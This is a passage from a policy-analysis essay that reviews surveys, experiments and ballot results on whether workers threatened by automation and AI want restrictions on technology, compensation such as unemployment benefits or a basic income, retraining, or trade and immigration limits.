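Surveys rarely spell out such details. Someone who ticks "tax firms that use robots" may want fewer robots, or may want firms to pay for the damage. Battiston and colleagues treat the robot tax as separate from both redistribution and constraints on big technology companies. Where researchers count support for the tax as support for restriction, some of those supporters may instead want compensation paid for by firms.

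### Slowing technology down in Spain

In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Gallego, Kuo and colleagues surveyed 3,100 people in the Spanish workforce in November and December 2018, asking separately about benefits and about slowing technology. In the control group, 66% wanted the government to speed up the adoption of new technology at work, and fewer than 5% wanted to slow it. Of those asked about their own job prospects over the next five years, 53% expected technology to help them and 19% expected it to harm them.

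The worried minority was more supportive of slowing technology, but not of compensating those who lose from it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most worried people scored 0.28 higher on support for slowing technology than otherwise similar people who were the most optimistic. Gallego and colleagues call this 28 percentage points. Because people chose between five answers, the difference is slightly more than one step, such as from "neither" to "somewhat slow down".

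The difference in support for higher unemployment benefits was −0.03 (95% confidence interval about −0.11 to +0.05), which rules out all but a small increase among worried people. They were also no more supportive of expanding public services and social benefits.

This is some of the clearest evidence against the third premise, but only one of the two policy questions mentioned a downside. The question about unemployment benefits said that taxes might have to rise, while the question about slowing technology didn't mention effects such as higher prices or lower growth. Some workers may have wanted better benefits but not higher taxes. The link between worry and support for slowing technology is also partly to be expected, since people who dislike new technology will tend both to report worry and to favor slowing it.

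An experiment in the survey addressed the second problem. Just before the policy questions, a third of participants answered neutral questions about technology at work, which brought the subject to mind. Others answered similar questions about trade or an environmental issue, or no such questions. Participants asked about technology were more willing than the control group to slow it down, but their support for benefits and social services barely differed.

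Gallego and colleagues expected worried people to react most strongly. They had measured worry only in the technology group, so they trained a machine-learning model on that group's answers and used it to predict how worried everyone would be. Thinking about technology raised support for slowing it among the predicted pessimists and had no effect on the predicted optimists. But the model relied on social and economic traits and political ideology, so the difference may come from one of those traits rather than from worry.

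Gallego and colleagues suggest three reasons why worried workers would choose to limit the technology. Many workers at risk have middle incomes and may expect to pay for redistribution without gaining much from it. They may also dislike change, and few politicians had presented compensation as an answer to automation.

Restriction can also protect workers more than unemployment benefits do, because it makes job loss less likely rather than only reducing the loss that follows. Suppose a claims clerk who lost her job would go a year without her $40,000 salary, then take a job that paid $5,000 a year less for ten years. Benefits worth half her pay for a year would cover $20,000 of her $90,000 loss. If a ban on automated claims handling kept her in her job, she would avoid the whole loss and also keep her colleagues and her standing at work.

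The Spanish figures on how many people want to slow technology are surely out of date. They come from four years before ChatGPT, when "new technologies at work" mostly meant computers and machines that people already knew. Worried people may still be more likely to favor restrictions, and if so, demand for restrictions should have grown as more people became worried.

### Income support or retraining

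Busemeyer and Tober (2023), in *Dealing with Technological Change*, argue that people who see a high risk of losing their jobs to technology prefer unemployment benefits to retraining because they would need money immediately. Data from 24 rich countries, using a question that made people trade policies off against each other, supported their argument.

The trade-off matters because most surveys let people support every policy. In Golin and Rauh's study, American workers became more supportive of public training after reading that their jobs were at greater risk than they had thought. This is consistent with Busemeyer and Tober's findings, because a worker can want both policies and still choose benefits when there is money for only one.

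If the government spends $10,000 on unemployment benefits for a clerk who has lost her job, the money arrives when her rent is due. If it spends the same amount on a course that raises her later pay by $2,000 a year, she has to finish the course, find a job that uses it, and work for five years to gain as much. At 60 she would probably be better off with the cash, but at 25 the course could be worth several times as much.

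Busemeyer and Tober also found that the preferences of people at high risk converge across different kinds of welfare state. Their need for income apparently matters more than the expectations they formed under their country's system. Kurer and Häusermann, in *Automation Risk, Social Policy Preferences, and Political Participation*, likewise find that workers at risk want income protection and don't support policies that invest in skills.

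These results support the third premise better than the Spanish ones do. One reason may be that choosing benefits from a fixed budget doesn't raise anyone's taxes, so a worker can prefer benefits to training and still oppose a tax increase to pay for either. Another possible reason is that comparing benefits with training can't show whether people would have preferred to restrict the technology. In *Preferred policy responses to technological change*, Busemeyer, Gandenberger and colleagues considered a broader set of options and found that people who feared losing their jobs favoured benefits, or a tax on robots and technology companies, over education and retraining.

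Workers can turn against technology for reasons other than fear of dismissal. Bicchi, Kuo and Gallego, in *Unpacking Technological Risks*, distinguish the risk of being replaced from "technostress" and from general apprehension about technology at work. A clerk who finds each new system exhausting but expects to keep her job has little use for unemployment benefits. She may also dread retraining, and slower adoption would help her most.

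### Who wants training and who wants restriction

Retraining is popular with the public as a whole. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Participants judged scenarios in which either generative AI or offshoring changed prices and the number of jobs, and they rated possible policy responses. According to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, retraining ranked first in both countries and among supporters of every party, followed by more regulatory oversight and then expanded safety nets.

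Some of this agreement may be superficial. Magistro points out that retraining could mean teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI affects less. A software company and a trade union could both favour retraining but disagree about what it should teach.

The conjoint results suggest that restriction could lose support once people see its costs. In every scenario, participants were at least as sensitive to changes in prices as to changes in employment. A law that banned AI to protect claims clerks' jobs would also prevent any fall in insurance premiums that AI might have brought, and many people would mind. In an earlier fairness experiment by the same researchers, lower prices also made automation much more acceptable.

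In the survey, people who expect AI to make workers more productive and create jobs tend to favour reskilling, education or social insurance, while those who expect it to replace workers tend to favour robot taxes and limits on immigration. Social insurance therefore seems to appeal more to people who see less need for it, which is awkward for the compensation argument.

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a paper by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, examines these beliefs in more detail, also with about 6,000 American and Canadian respondents. The researchers sorted people into four groups by their pattern of answers about prices, product quality and jobs (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or stop job losses,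 such as heavy regulation or bans. More optimistic people preferred policies that help workers adapt, including retraining and financial help for those moving to a new industry.

Politics could explain part of this. People who expect AI to help workers tend to be more liberal, and liberals would probably favour social insurance even without AI. Conservatives' support for immigration limits isn't new either. But conservatives don't usually want new taxes on businesses, so party loyalty can't easily explain why people who expect AI to replace workers favour robot taxes. Their beliefs about AI probably matter too.

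These beliefs are also about the economy in general. A nurse may expect AI to replace millions of office workers but feel safe in her own job, so she has no insurance motive. The North American results link pessimism about AI to support for restricting it, but they are weaker evidence of what a clerk who expects to lose her own job would want.

### When people want strict rules

People's demand for restriction also depends on what they think society gets in return for the lost jobs. In *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) report a survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States from 2024 and 2025. Respondents said how strictly governments should regulate AI at work in scenarios that varied the effects on jobs and profits. Demand for strict rules was highest when firms cut jobs without making extra profit, and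 it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

Surprisingly, the result about profits suggests that people object more to layoffs that achieve nothing than to firms enriching themselves at workers' expense. Otherwise, they should want the strictest rules when layoffs raise profits. If an insurer replaces 200 clerks and earns an extra $8 million, the government can tax that profit and pay the clerks, but if the insurer earns nothing extra, there is no gain to share. Participants may not have reasoned this way, and some may think that profitable firms will hire again later.

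Left-wing participants wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the scenario changed answers across the political spectrum. Sacchi and Buzzelli found that radical-right voters were as sensitive to the effects on jobs as anyone else.

Majorities in all 11 countries also wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, ranging from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. This is weaker evidence of demand for restriction in the sense used here, because such an authority might deal mostly with privacy or dangerous uses and not with layoffs.

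News about jobs doesn't reliably increase demand for regulation. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) ran a survey experiment that showed people news about technology's impact on either routine or white-collar work. On average, support for regulating AI changed only modestly. People who knew more about technology reacted strongly to the news about AI, perhaps because they could more easily see what it meant for particular jobs. If so, demand for restriction could grow as ordinary workers become more familiar with AI. But knowledgeable people also differ from others in education and occupation, so their knowledge may not be why they reacted strongly.

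### What the popularity of a policy can show

In American polls from 2026, majorities support nearly every kind of policy. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports results for 79 policies, including wage insurance, new taxes on AI and a public investment fund. Participants read very short arguments for and against a policy, then said whether they supported or opposed it. Supporters outnumbered opponents for 61 of the 79 policies, and by at least 15 points for 48 of them. The top dozen all led by at least 40 points, with at least 70% in support and at most 30% opposed. Policies on training and the labour market did best.

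Participants couldn't say that they were undecided, which affects the margins. Suppose 40% support a tax on AI firms, 25% oppose it and 35% have no opinion. If the undecided split evenly when they have to choose, the tax leads by 15 points. If two thirds of them choose the tax, it leads by 27 points, and if only one third do, by 3. A forced choice reasonably imitates a referendum, in which voters also have to pick a side, although undecided citizens can stay at home. It doesn't show that people have firm opinions. A one-sentence argument against a policy is also much milder than an industry-funded campaign.

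CSAIP also has an interest in the results, because it develops economic policies to spread the gains from AI. The post presents the findings as support for "most progressive economic policies". Any bias is more likely to come from how the policies were chosen and worded than from the counting. CSAIP did publish the results for the 18 policies that failed. It also warns that popular policies aren't necessarily effective and says it doesn't endorse policies just because they poll well.

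The more basic problem is that a policy's popularity doesn't show whether the threat of AI increased support for it. If 70% of people support a policy, the same share might have supported it anyway. In Ladreit's experiment, most people backed retraining and financial help for laid-off workers whether or not they had read about machines.

CSAIP's own results support this. Of the 48 policies that mention AI directly, 31 had majority support. If CSAIP counted both totals in the same way, so did 30 of the 31 policies that don't mention AI. AI clearly isn't what makes these policies popular, but the difference doesn't prove that mentioning AI lowers support, because the general policies may be more familiar or less radical.

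Support for compensation seems to depend heavily on who pays. According to Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, 74% of American voters support a tax on AI companies to fund training for displaced workers, and 70% support one to fund higher unemployment insurance. Support falls to 59% if the money funds a universal basic income. The gap between training and unemployment insurance is small in this poll, perhaps because voters expect someone else to pay for both. Voters could still end up paying part of the tax if AI companies raise their prices and customers such as insurers pass the increase on.

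Some voters would go well beyond a tax. In a survey of 1,690 adults described in The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, 69% supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund. Yet CSAIP's polling partner, Blue Rose Research (2026), concludes that the public wants the government to protect people and make the economy fairer, not to run the industry or "hand out checks". Fortune (2026) similarly interprets a Milken and Harris poll as showing that workers want help with the transition more than a check, although they also back wage insurance.

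These findings are easier to reconcile if people dislike paying others to stay out of work but accept payments tied to losing a job or taking a new one, such as unemployment insurance and wage insurance. A public fund could also own shares in companies without running them, but whether it would compensate anyone depends on how it spent the dividends.

### Votes against data centres

American voters had a chance to restrict AI in practice on 3 November 2026, when localities in ten states held 41 votes on data centres, the large computing facilities that run AI and other online services. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 40 results against data centres. Voters approved 27 measures to limit or oppose them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures in favour of data centres, four of which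 would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio, from housing to industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

These votes are better evidence of willingness to restrict the technology than survey answers are, because all but nine of the 40 were binding. A town that bans data centres may give up jobs, investment and property tax revenue, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

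The places that voted weren't typical of the country, though. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters sided against data centres and that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. People start initiatives where a project has already made them angry, so 77% probably overstates opposition elsewhere. Even so, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area, and 48% of all Americans opposed it strongly.

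It's much less clear that these voters wanted to protect jobs from AI. The evidence on their motives comes mostly from campaigners, reporters and opinion polls. Mahoney quotes an organiser in northern Florida who heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door, and also describes worries about water and air pollution. Trapnell adds noise, land use and pressure on the power grid. The Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that more people saw data centres as bad for the environment and for energy costs than had done so in January. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* attributes the opposition to these local problems rather than to hostility towards AI.

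Fear of AI may have played some part in these votes. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz 2026) lists the economic impact of AI development among voters' concerns. A local data centre may also be the only part of the AI industry that someone who fears for her job can vote on. But banning it wouldn't protect her, because her employer can use AI that runs on computers in another state. If job fears mattered much, neighbourhoods with many AI-exposed workers should have voted more heavily for limits than otherwise similar neighbourhoods with the same power company. Researchers could test this with precinct results.

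The ballots also gave voters little chance to choose compensation. The closest was a measure approved by voters in Perry, Ohio, which requires developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Most of the other measures were about whether or where companies could build, and didn't let voters accept a data centre in return for, say, lower electricity bills. So the results can't show whether people would have preferred compensation to a ban, even for the local costs that seem to have mattered most.

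## Basic income, the value of work, and the referendums

A universal basic income would be the largest form of compensation, and its supporters have long expected automation to make it popular. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2016) compares the coming labour market to musical chairs, because machines will leave too few jobs for everyone who wants one, and argues that society can then no longer insist that people earn their income. The University of Bath's *Automation and labour market change may make basic income a reality* (2019) adds that an unconditional payment suits an uncertain future because it works whatever happens to people's jobs and families.

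This prediction about public opinion assumes that people expect AI to destroy jobs permanently, want cash more than new jobs or public services, and accept paying it to everyone, including people who keep their jobs. A claims clerk who expects AI to replace her might still want help finding other work, or want cash only for people who lose their jobs.

Many people expect large job losses, but fewer expect to lose their own job. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Just 23% Think Artificial Intelligence Could Do Their Job*, 64% of American adults think AI will probably do most jobs in 25 years. In Jacobs's survey from June and July 2026, 37% of workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years.

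Some workers who expected AI to replace them still thought it would be good for the availability of work in their industry. This was the view of 23% of those who worked mainly for the money, and between 44% and 54% of those who worked mainly for purpose, company or status. Workers with this view may expect to move to a new job, in which case they would need support for a few months rather than for life.

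### Do people at risk want it more?

In *Automation and the future of the welfare state* (2020), Dermont and Weisstanner repeated Thewissen and Rueda's analysis of routine work with newer European Social Survey data, collected in 21 countries in 2016 and 2017. This round also included a question about a basic income, described as a monthly payment to everyone that would cover essential living costs, replace many other benefits and be paid for by taxes.

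People in more routine jobs again supported redistribution more, but they were no more likely to support a basic income. The estimate for basic income was slightly negative and not statistically significant. It was about as precise as the estimate for redistribution, so noisy answers probably don't explain the difference.

The two policies also appealed to different people. Young and highly educated people tended to favour a basic income but oppose reducing income differences. Union members supported both policies more than non-members did, but the gap was much smaller for basic income.

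Unemployed people were much more favourable to a basic income. Dermont and Weisstanner conclude that people come to support it once they actually lose a job. That may be right, but they compared different people at one point in time, and unemployed people differ from routine workers in other ways besides having lost a job.

A threatened worker might want benefits but not a basic income, because a basic income requires a much higher tax. Suppose AI eliminates 100 of 1,000 jobs, and the 900 people who keep theirs earn $45,000 on average. Paying $15,000 to each person who lost a job would require a 3.7% tax on wages, while paying it to all 1,000 people would require a 37% tax.

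| Wage of someone who keeps their job | Net cost to them of paying only people who lost jobs | Net cost to them of paying everyone |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $900 | −$5,700 (a gain) |
| $45,000 | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| $90,000 | $3,300 | $18,300 |

Both schemes pay a worker $15,000 if she loses her job. This protection costs someone on the average wage the same under either scheme, because the basic income returns most of her extra tax. Someone on $90,000 pays more than five times as much for it under the basic income. A worker who fears losing her job therefore has a reason to want the $15,000 herself, but not to want everyone else to receive it too. The comparison also makes the basic income look better than it should, because it assumes that a 37% tax wouldn't make anyone work less.

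A basic income has an advantage for people who can't claim unemployment insurance, such as graduates who were never hired. If AI mostly harms such people, demand for a basic income could grow among the young while older office workers still prefer ordinary benefits.

### Perceived risk and party

American evidence gives more support to the idea that threatened workers want a basic income, at least when researchers measure the threat by asking workers about it. In *They're Coming for You!*, Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson surveyed 3,600 users of the online work platform Mechanical Turk in November 2019. Respondents rated on a four-point scale how likely robots or computers were to replace their own job in their lifetime. The researchers also matched employed respondents' occupations to expert ratings of how easily machines could take them over.

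The expert ratings didn't consistently predict support for a basic income, but workers' own ratings did. After adjustment for income, education, ideology and other traits, workers who thought they were very likely to be replaced scored about 0.6 points higher on a five-point support scale than those who thought it not at all likely. The gap was about 0.8 points among Republicans and 0.3 among Democrats. Democrats mostly supported a basic income whether or not they expected to be replaced. Republicans who weren't worried about replacement tended to oppose it, while those who were worried were closer to neutral.

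One reason for the contrast with Europe may be that perceived risk and occupational risk were barely related in this sample. Another may be the wording of the American survey, which described a payment from the government regardless of need or work and didn't mention taxes or the loss of other benefits. European routine workers might also have been more favourable to a basic income if it had seemed to cost them nothing.

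*Automation and Support for a Universal Basic Income* (Kirkpatrick and Hmielowski, 2025) found a similar pattern in American survey data from the Pew Research Center. People who had heard more about automation were more anxious about it, and anxious people were more supportive of a basic income. The link between awareness and anxiety was stronger among people with lower incomes or less education. Kirkpatrick and Hmielowski interpret these results to mean that awareness raises support partly by making people anxious, but people who already feel insecure may pay more attention to news about automation.

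In Golin and Rauh's experiment, bad news about participants' own jobs made them want a larger basic income, but only on a fragile measure. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasts had no effect. Perceived risk is associated with support for a basic income, but there is only weak evidence that making people feel more at risk increases their support.

### The Swiss vote of 2016

On 5 June 2016, Switzerland became the first country to hold a national vote on an unconditional basic income. The initiative would have added an article to the constitution. Its text, in the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «Für ein bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen»* (2015), begins in translation: "The Confederation shall provide for the introduction of an unconditional basic income." The payment was meant to allow the whole population to live in dignity and take part in public life,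 and a later law would have set its amount and funding.

Voters therefore had to decide without knowing what they would receive or pay. The business federation economiesuisse, which opposed the initiative, wrote in *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen* (2016) that the initiators had suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and 625 for each child. A couple with two children would have received 6,250 francs a month without either parent working. Yet *Swiss say 'no thanks' to basic income for all* (2016) reported that 2,500 francs would hardly cover one person's basic living costs. The proposal could seem too generous to taxpayers and too small to someone who expected to live on it.

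The basic income also offered little to many workers who feared losing their jobs. According to economiesuisse, it would have replaced social benefits except where those were higher. A clerk entitled to 4,000 francs a month in unemployment benefits would presumably still have received 4,000 francs in total. She would have gained only after those benefits ran out, and she might have paid higher taxes while she worked.

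In the vote, 76.9% rejected the initiative on a turnout of 47.0% (Colombo, De Rocchi and colleagues, 2016, *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 5. Juni 2016*). Still, a spokesman for the initiative told reporters that the Yes share was clearly higher than the campaign had expected, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF.

Automation was one of several arguments for the initiative. Dermont and Weisstanner say that supporters cited it, and the press report on the result mentions poverty, inequality and the growing scarcity of good, steady jobs. Someone could vote Yes for any of these reasons without expecting to lose her own job to a machine.

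According to survey evidence in the referendum database Swissvotes, people voted No mainly because of unanswered questions about funding and damage to work incentives. The proposal won the votes of 56% of Green supporters, 39% of Social Democrats and far smaller shares of voters in the centre and on the right. Similarly, in the European survey results, basic income didn't appeal much to traditional supporters of the welfare state.

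### Why a No vote doesn't measure the effect of a job threat

The Swiss result alone does not show whether fear of automation raised support for the initiative. Support might have been 23% even without that fear, or the fear might have raised it from 13% to 23%. A ten-point effect would be large by the standards of the experiments, but the initiative would have lost by the same landslide. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare the votes of people with threatened and safe jobs who were otherwise alike.

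Even that comparison could miss a real demand for compensation. If the clerk wanted better unemployment benefits because of automation, she couldn't vote for them in the referendum, and she might have voted No because she thought a basic income would put existing benefits at risk. Small changes in fear are also hard to detect in votes on a costly proposal. If she expected the scheme to cost her 1,000 francs a month while she was working, becoming slightly more worried about her job probably wouldn't change her vote.

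In October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, about 63% of voters in Hamburg rejected a much smaller proposal. It would have set up a publicly funded trial to give about 2,000 residents a basic income for three years.

A trial costs far less than a national scheme, so cost is a less convincing explanation for the defeat in Hamburg. But the vote is even weaker evidence of whether threatened workers want protection, because each of the city's roughly 1.9 million residents had only about a one in a thousand chance of receiving the money. Someone could also favour a basic income but think a trial was a waste of money, or oppose it but want the evidence. Support was higher in Hamburg than in Switzerland, but the proposals were too different for the gap to show that AI made basic income more popular.

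### Jobs or cash

Polls can separate the desire for cash from the cost of a particular scheme by asking people to imagine that AI has already taken over most work. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to choose between two such futures. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in April that 52% preferred a future in which everyone had a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions, 39% preferred one in which everyone had a guaranteed income and work was no longer central, and 9% had no preference.

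More people chose jobs than guaranteed income in every region with enough respondents, though only by 47% to 41% in North America. Even people in financial difficulty preferred jobs, except that those who also disliked their current job were about evenly split. People who chose jobs often talked about purpose, identity and social contact, and some feared that idleness would lead to crime or drug use. Supporters of guaranteed income said people could do meaningful things without having to work to survive.

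However, the question made jobs look unusually attractive. Only 27% of respondents said their current job met their own definition of a good one, and a job with shorter hours and better conditions would be an improvement for most of the others. People can also work while receiving a basic income. The result shows that people value work, but it doesn't show that they would reject cash if they could have both.

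Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Perrigo, suggests another reason for the result: people trust their own ability to get ahead through work more than they trust the AI economy to provide a stable income. Someone with this view might like the idea of a basic income but expect a future government to cut it.

Other answers in the survey support her interpretation. When asked what they wanted for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent directly to people and 9% chose government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. In the survey, 56% said they distrusted their government. People may support cash partly because they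 don't want officials to control the money.

The survey also gives mixed evidence on whether people accept paying everyone. When asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% said AI is built on shared human knowledge, and 32% wanted to compensate people for lost jobs. The first reason is an argument for including everyone. But if money were limited, 55% would rather give more to fewer people in genuine need than spread it thinly.

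The sample isn't representative of the world, because respondents came from an online research platform and 67% were under 35. But a much larger American poll, described by Bharat Ramamurti in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, points the same way. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Overall, respondents preferred a government jobs guarantee to a basic income. People who had voted Democratic in both 2020 and 2024 leaned towards a basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred guaranteed jobs.

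The same respondents wanted the public to share in AI companies' profits. Many people therefore seem to want the gains from AI redistributed but would rather receive their share through a job. If so, a party could meet the demand for compensation by offering public jobs, though it would have to find useful work that machines couldn't do more cheaply.

### When technology companies pay

A basic income looks more popular when pollsters say technology companies will pay for it. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), 62% of 1,067 likely American voters supported such a scheme in spring 2025, while 22% opposed it. Pollsters first told respondents that many economists expect AI to eliminate millions of jobs over the next decade. They then asked whether, if that happened, respondents would support a programme that "taxes big technology companies" and gives every American enough income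 for basic necessities.

In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 65% of Democrats, 55% of Republicans and 60% of self-described conservatives supported the scheme. Only 24% of conservatives supported it strongly, and 36% did so somewhat. With 374 conservatives in the sample, the margin of error on the 60% is about five points either way.

This seems to conflict with Haglin and colleagues' finding that Republicans generally oppose a basic income. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Their question stressed that people would get the money regardless of need or work. The Rasmussen question assumed mass job loss, named an unpopular payer and listed necessities such as housing and food, without using the term "basic income".

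The pollster worked with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Rasmussen Reports quotes a Heartland research fellow calling the scheme "socialistic" and the result "a stunning development". Heartland had no obvious reason to show that a basic income was popular, although alarming results may help it warn conservatives about AI. More importantly, every respondent read about job losses, so the poll can't show whether the threat raised support.

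Fewer people support basic income when they would have to pay for it themselves. In an older Gallup poll, 48% of Americans supported what it called a universal basic income, although it would cover only workers who lost their jobs to AI. Of those supporters, 46% would pay higher personal taxes for it (about 22% of everyone asked), while 80% wanted companies to pay more.

Even a payment funded by AI companies was only slightly more popular than some other policies in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, which let people choose as many policies as they liked. A tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans came first, with 39.9%, followed by free retraining with 37.3% and easier access to unemployment benefits with 36.3%. Training also did well in CSAIP's ranking, and there is little sign that Americans regard a dividend as the obvious answer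 to AI.

### How many people would give up work for an income

Jacobs measured attachment to work by asking people what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their jobs. The offers started at 60% of their current salary and rose in steps of ten percentage points to 120%. Workers would also have kept benefits such as health insurance and pensions.

A slight majority would leave for 80% of their salary, and about 75% would leave for all of it, but 20% would not leave even for 120%. The share refusing was 16% in the United Kingdom, 18% in the United States and Denmark, and 29% in India, where the online sample was unusually educated and urban. Low and high earners refused at almost the same rate.

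In Jacobs's model, the lowest income T* that would persuade someone to leave is

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

Here M is her pay, N_W is the nonmonetary value she gets from working, N_NW is the nonmonetary value she would get from not working, and α is how much she values an extra dollar. Suppose a clerk earns $40,000 a year. If the purpose and companionship she gets from her job are worth $6,000 a year more to her than what she would do instead, she would need at least $46,000 a year to leave. If she values her free time $10,000 a year more than those parts of her job, $30,000 would be enough.

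Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers, but might not make up for what they lose besides pay. His results support this most clearly for the fifth of people who refused every offer. Under the model, full pay would compensate the 75% who would leave for their full salary for losing the job. But being replaced by a machine may feel worse than choosing to leave, especially for people who care about status.

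For most people, the size of the payment may be a bigger obstacle than the loss of meaning. The lowest offer in the survey would pay this clerk $24,000 a year. A basic income of $15,000 would replace less than 38% of her salary, and the survey didn't test whether anyone would leave work for so little.

These answers are weak evidence about how people would vote on a basic income, because the survey offered money only to people who stopped working, whereas a basic income goes to everyone. Someone who loves her job could vote for one as insurance, or because she would like an extra $15,000. Others would use it to change what they do. 55% of workers motivated mainly by status said they would spend their time looking for paid work or starting a business if they lost their job and received a basic income.

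Someone who would accept full pay to stop working could still vote against offering it to everyone. If 100 workers each earned $40,000 and 75 of them left on full pay, the payments would cost $3 million a year, while the other 25 would earn only $1 million in total. Taxes on those wages couldn't cover the payments, so the money would have to come from another source, such as the profits of companies using AI. Swiss voters who worried about funding and work incentives may have reasoned this way.

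The people most attached to their work may not vote No either. Jacobs asked them about giving up a job they still had. If an insurer replaces its clerks with AI, a clerk who would have refused 120% of her salary to quit can no longer choose to stay. She may then support a basic income because she needs the money, but still prefer a politician who promises to bring her job back.

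## Why job loss to machines can raise demand for trade barriers and immigration limits

Politicians who promise to bring back lost jobs tend to talk about foreigners rather than machines. *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021) reports that by April 2020 Donald Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets, but "automation", "robot" or "technology" in only 29. Yet imports explain a fairly small part of job losses. *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2020) cites an estimate that Chinese imports caused about 10% of American manufacturing job losses in the 2000s, or nearly 20% with indirect effects.

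Workers may respond to automation by asking for tariffs or fewer immigrants even if they blame technology. Such demands are therefore not enough to show that the fourth premise of the compensation argument, that workers blame technology, is wrong.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Misattribution means blaming trade or immigration for job losses that technology caused. A claims clerk whose insurer replaces half her department with software might believe the work went to India.

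A worker might know that software took the jobs and still want to restrict foreigners. If she likes technology, or thinks nobody can stop it, she could reason that fewer of the remaining jobs should go to immigrants. This could be called substitute protection, because limits on foreigners take the place of limits on machines.

A third possibility is that job loss, whatever its cause, makes people anxious and therefore more nationalist, even if they have no view about which policy would help.

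Researchers can test these explanations by telling people that technology caused some job losses and measuring support for tariffs and immigration limits. What each explanation predicts depends on the comparison group:

| Explanation | Compared with people who read about the same job losses but not the cause | Compared with people who read about no job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Support falls | Little change |
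| Substitute protection | Support doesn't fall | Support rises |
| General insecurity | No change | Support rises |

People who lose jobs to machines may support trade barriers as a substitute for protection from automation, or because insecurity makes them more nationalist. These two explanations can be hard to tell apart. If insecurity is the cause, people should become more nationalist after any job loss, whereas people looking for a substitute should want tariffs only when they expect tariffs to help workers.

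### One factory closure, six reasons

Di Tella and Rodrik surveyed Americans on Mechanical Turk in mid-2018 and analysed 5,685 responses. Participants read a news story about a garment plant. In six versions, the plant faced closure with 900 jobs at risk, and only the reason differed. The control group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no job losses. Everyone then chose whether the federal government should give financial help to workers who lose their jobs (such as unemployment benefits or training), limit garment imports (such as through tariffs), or do nothing.

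| Reason for the closure | Financial help | Import limits | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure (control group) | 68% | 10% | 21% |
| New technology | 72% | 16% | 13% |
| Falling demand | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Bad management | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Production moves to France | 64% | 25% | 12% |
| Production moves to Cambodia | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| Production moves to Cambodia, where labour abuses can be common | 61% | 30% | 9% |

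The figures for financial help and for doing nothing are approximate outside the control group because they are calculated from the paper's rounded persuasion rates.

When technology caused the closure, support for import limits rose by 6 percentage points. Participants had just read the true cause, so a mistaken belief about it can't easily explain the increase. Support for financial help rose by about 3 points, but this was only borderline significant. So even when people know that machines are responsible, much of the extra demand for government action is for trade barriers.

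General insecurity doesn't explain the whole pattern either. The story about bad management described the same job losses and the same "devastating consequences" for workers, yet support for import limits barely changed. Di Tella and Rodrik argue that tariffs also help employers, and people don't want to reward managers who failed. The bad-management story was also the only one that significantly raised support for financial help. People evidently consider whom a policy would benefit, which fits substitute protection better than a general turn to nationalism.

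However, the survey didn't offer limits on automation. People who wanted the government to save jobs, not just help those who lost them, could only choose import limits. Some of the 6 points may therefore come from people who would rather have limited automation. Participants could also choose only one response, so some who chose import limits after offshoring probably wanted financial help too. The lower support for financial help therefore doesn't mean that people thought those workers deserved less.

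The effect of the technology story also varied by political affiliation. Support for import limits rose from 17% to 25% among Trump supporters but stayed at 7% to 8% among Clinton supporters. The story about offshoring to Cambodia raised support in both groups, to 56% among Trump supporters and 16% among Clinton supporters.

Support for import limits could also rise if workers wrongly blame trade for jobs lost to machines. In the experiment, about 16% of people chose import limits when they knew that technology was the cause, compared with 31% when they read that production was moving to Cambodia. Suppose machines eliminate 100 jobs, and 40 of the workers wrongly believe that the jobs went to Cambodia. If they respond like the people in the experiment, about 22 of the 100 will choose import limits, compared with about 16 if they all knew the real cause.

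### Do people blame the wrong cause?
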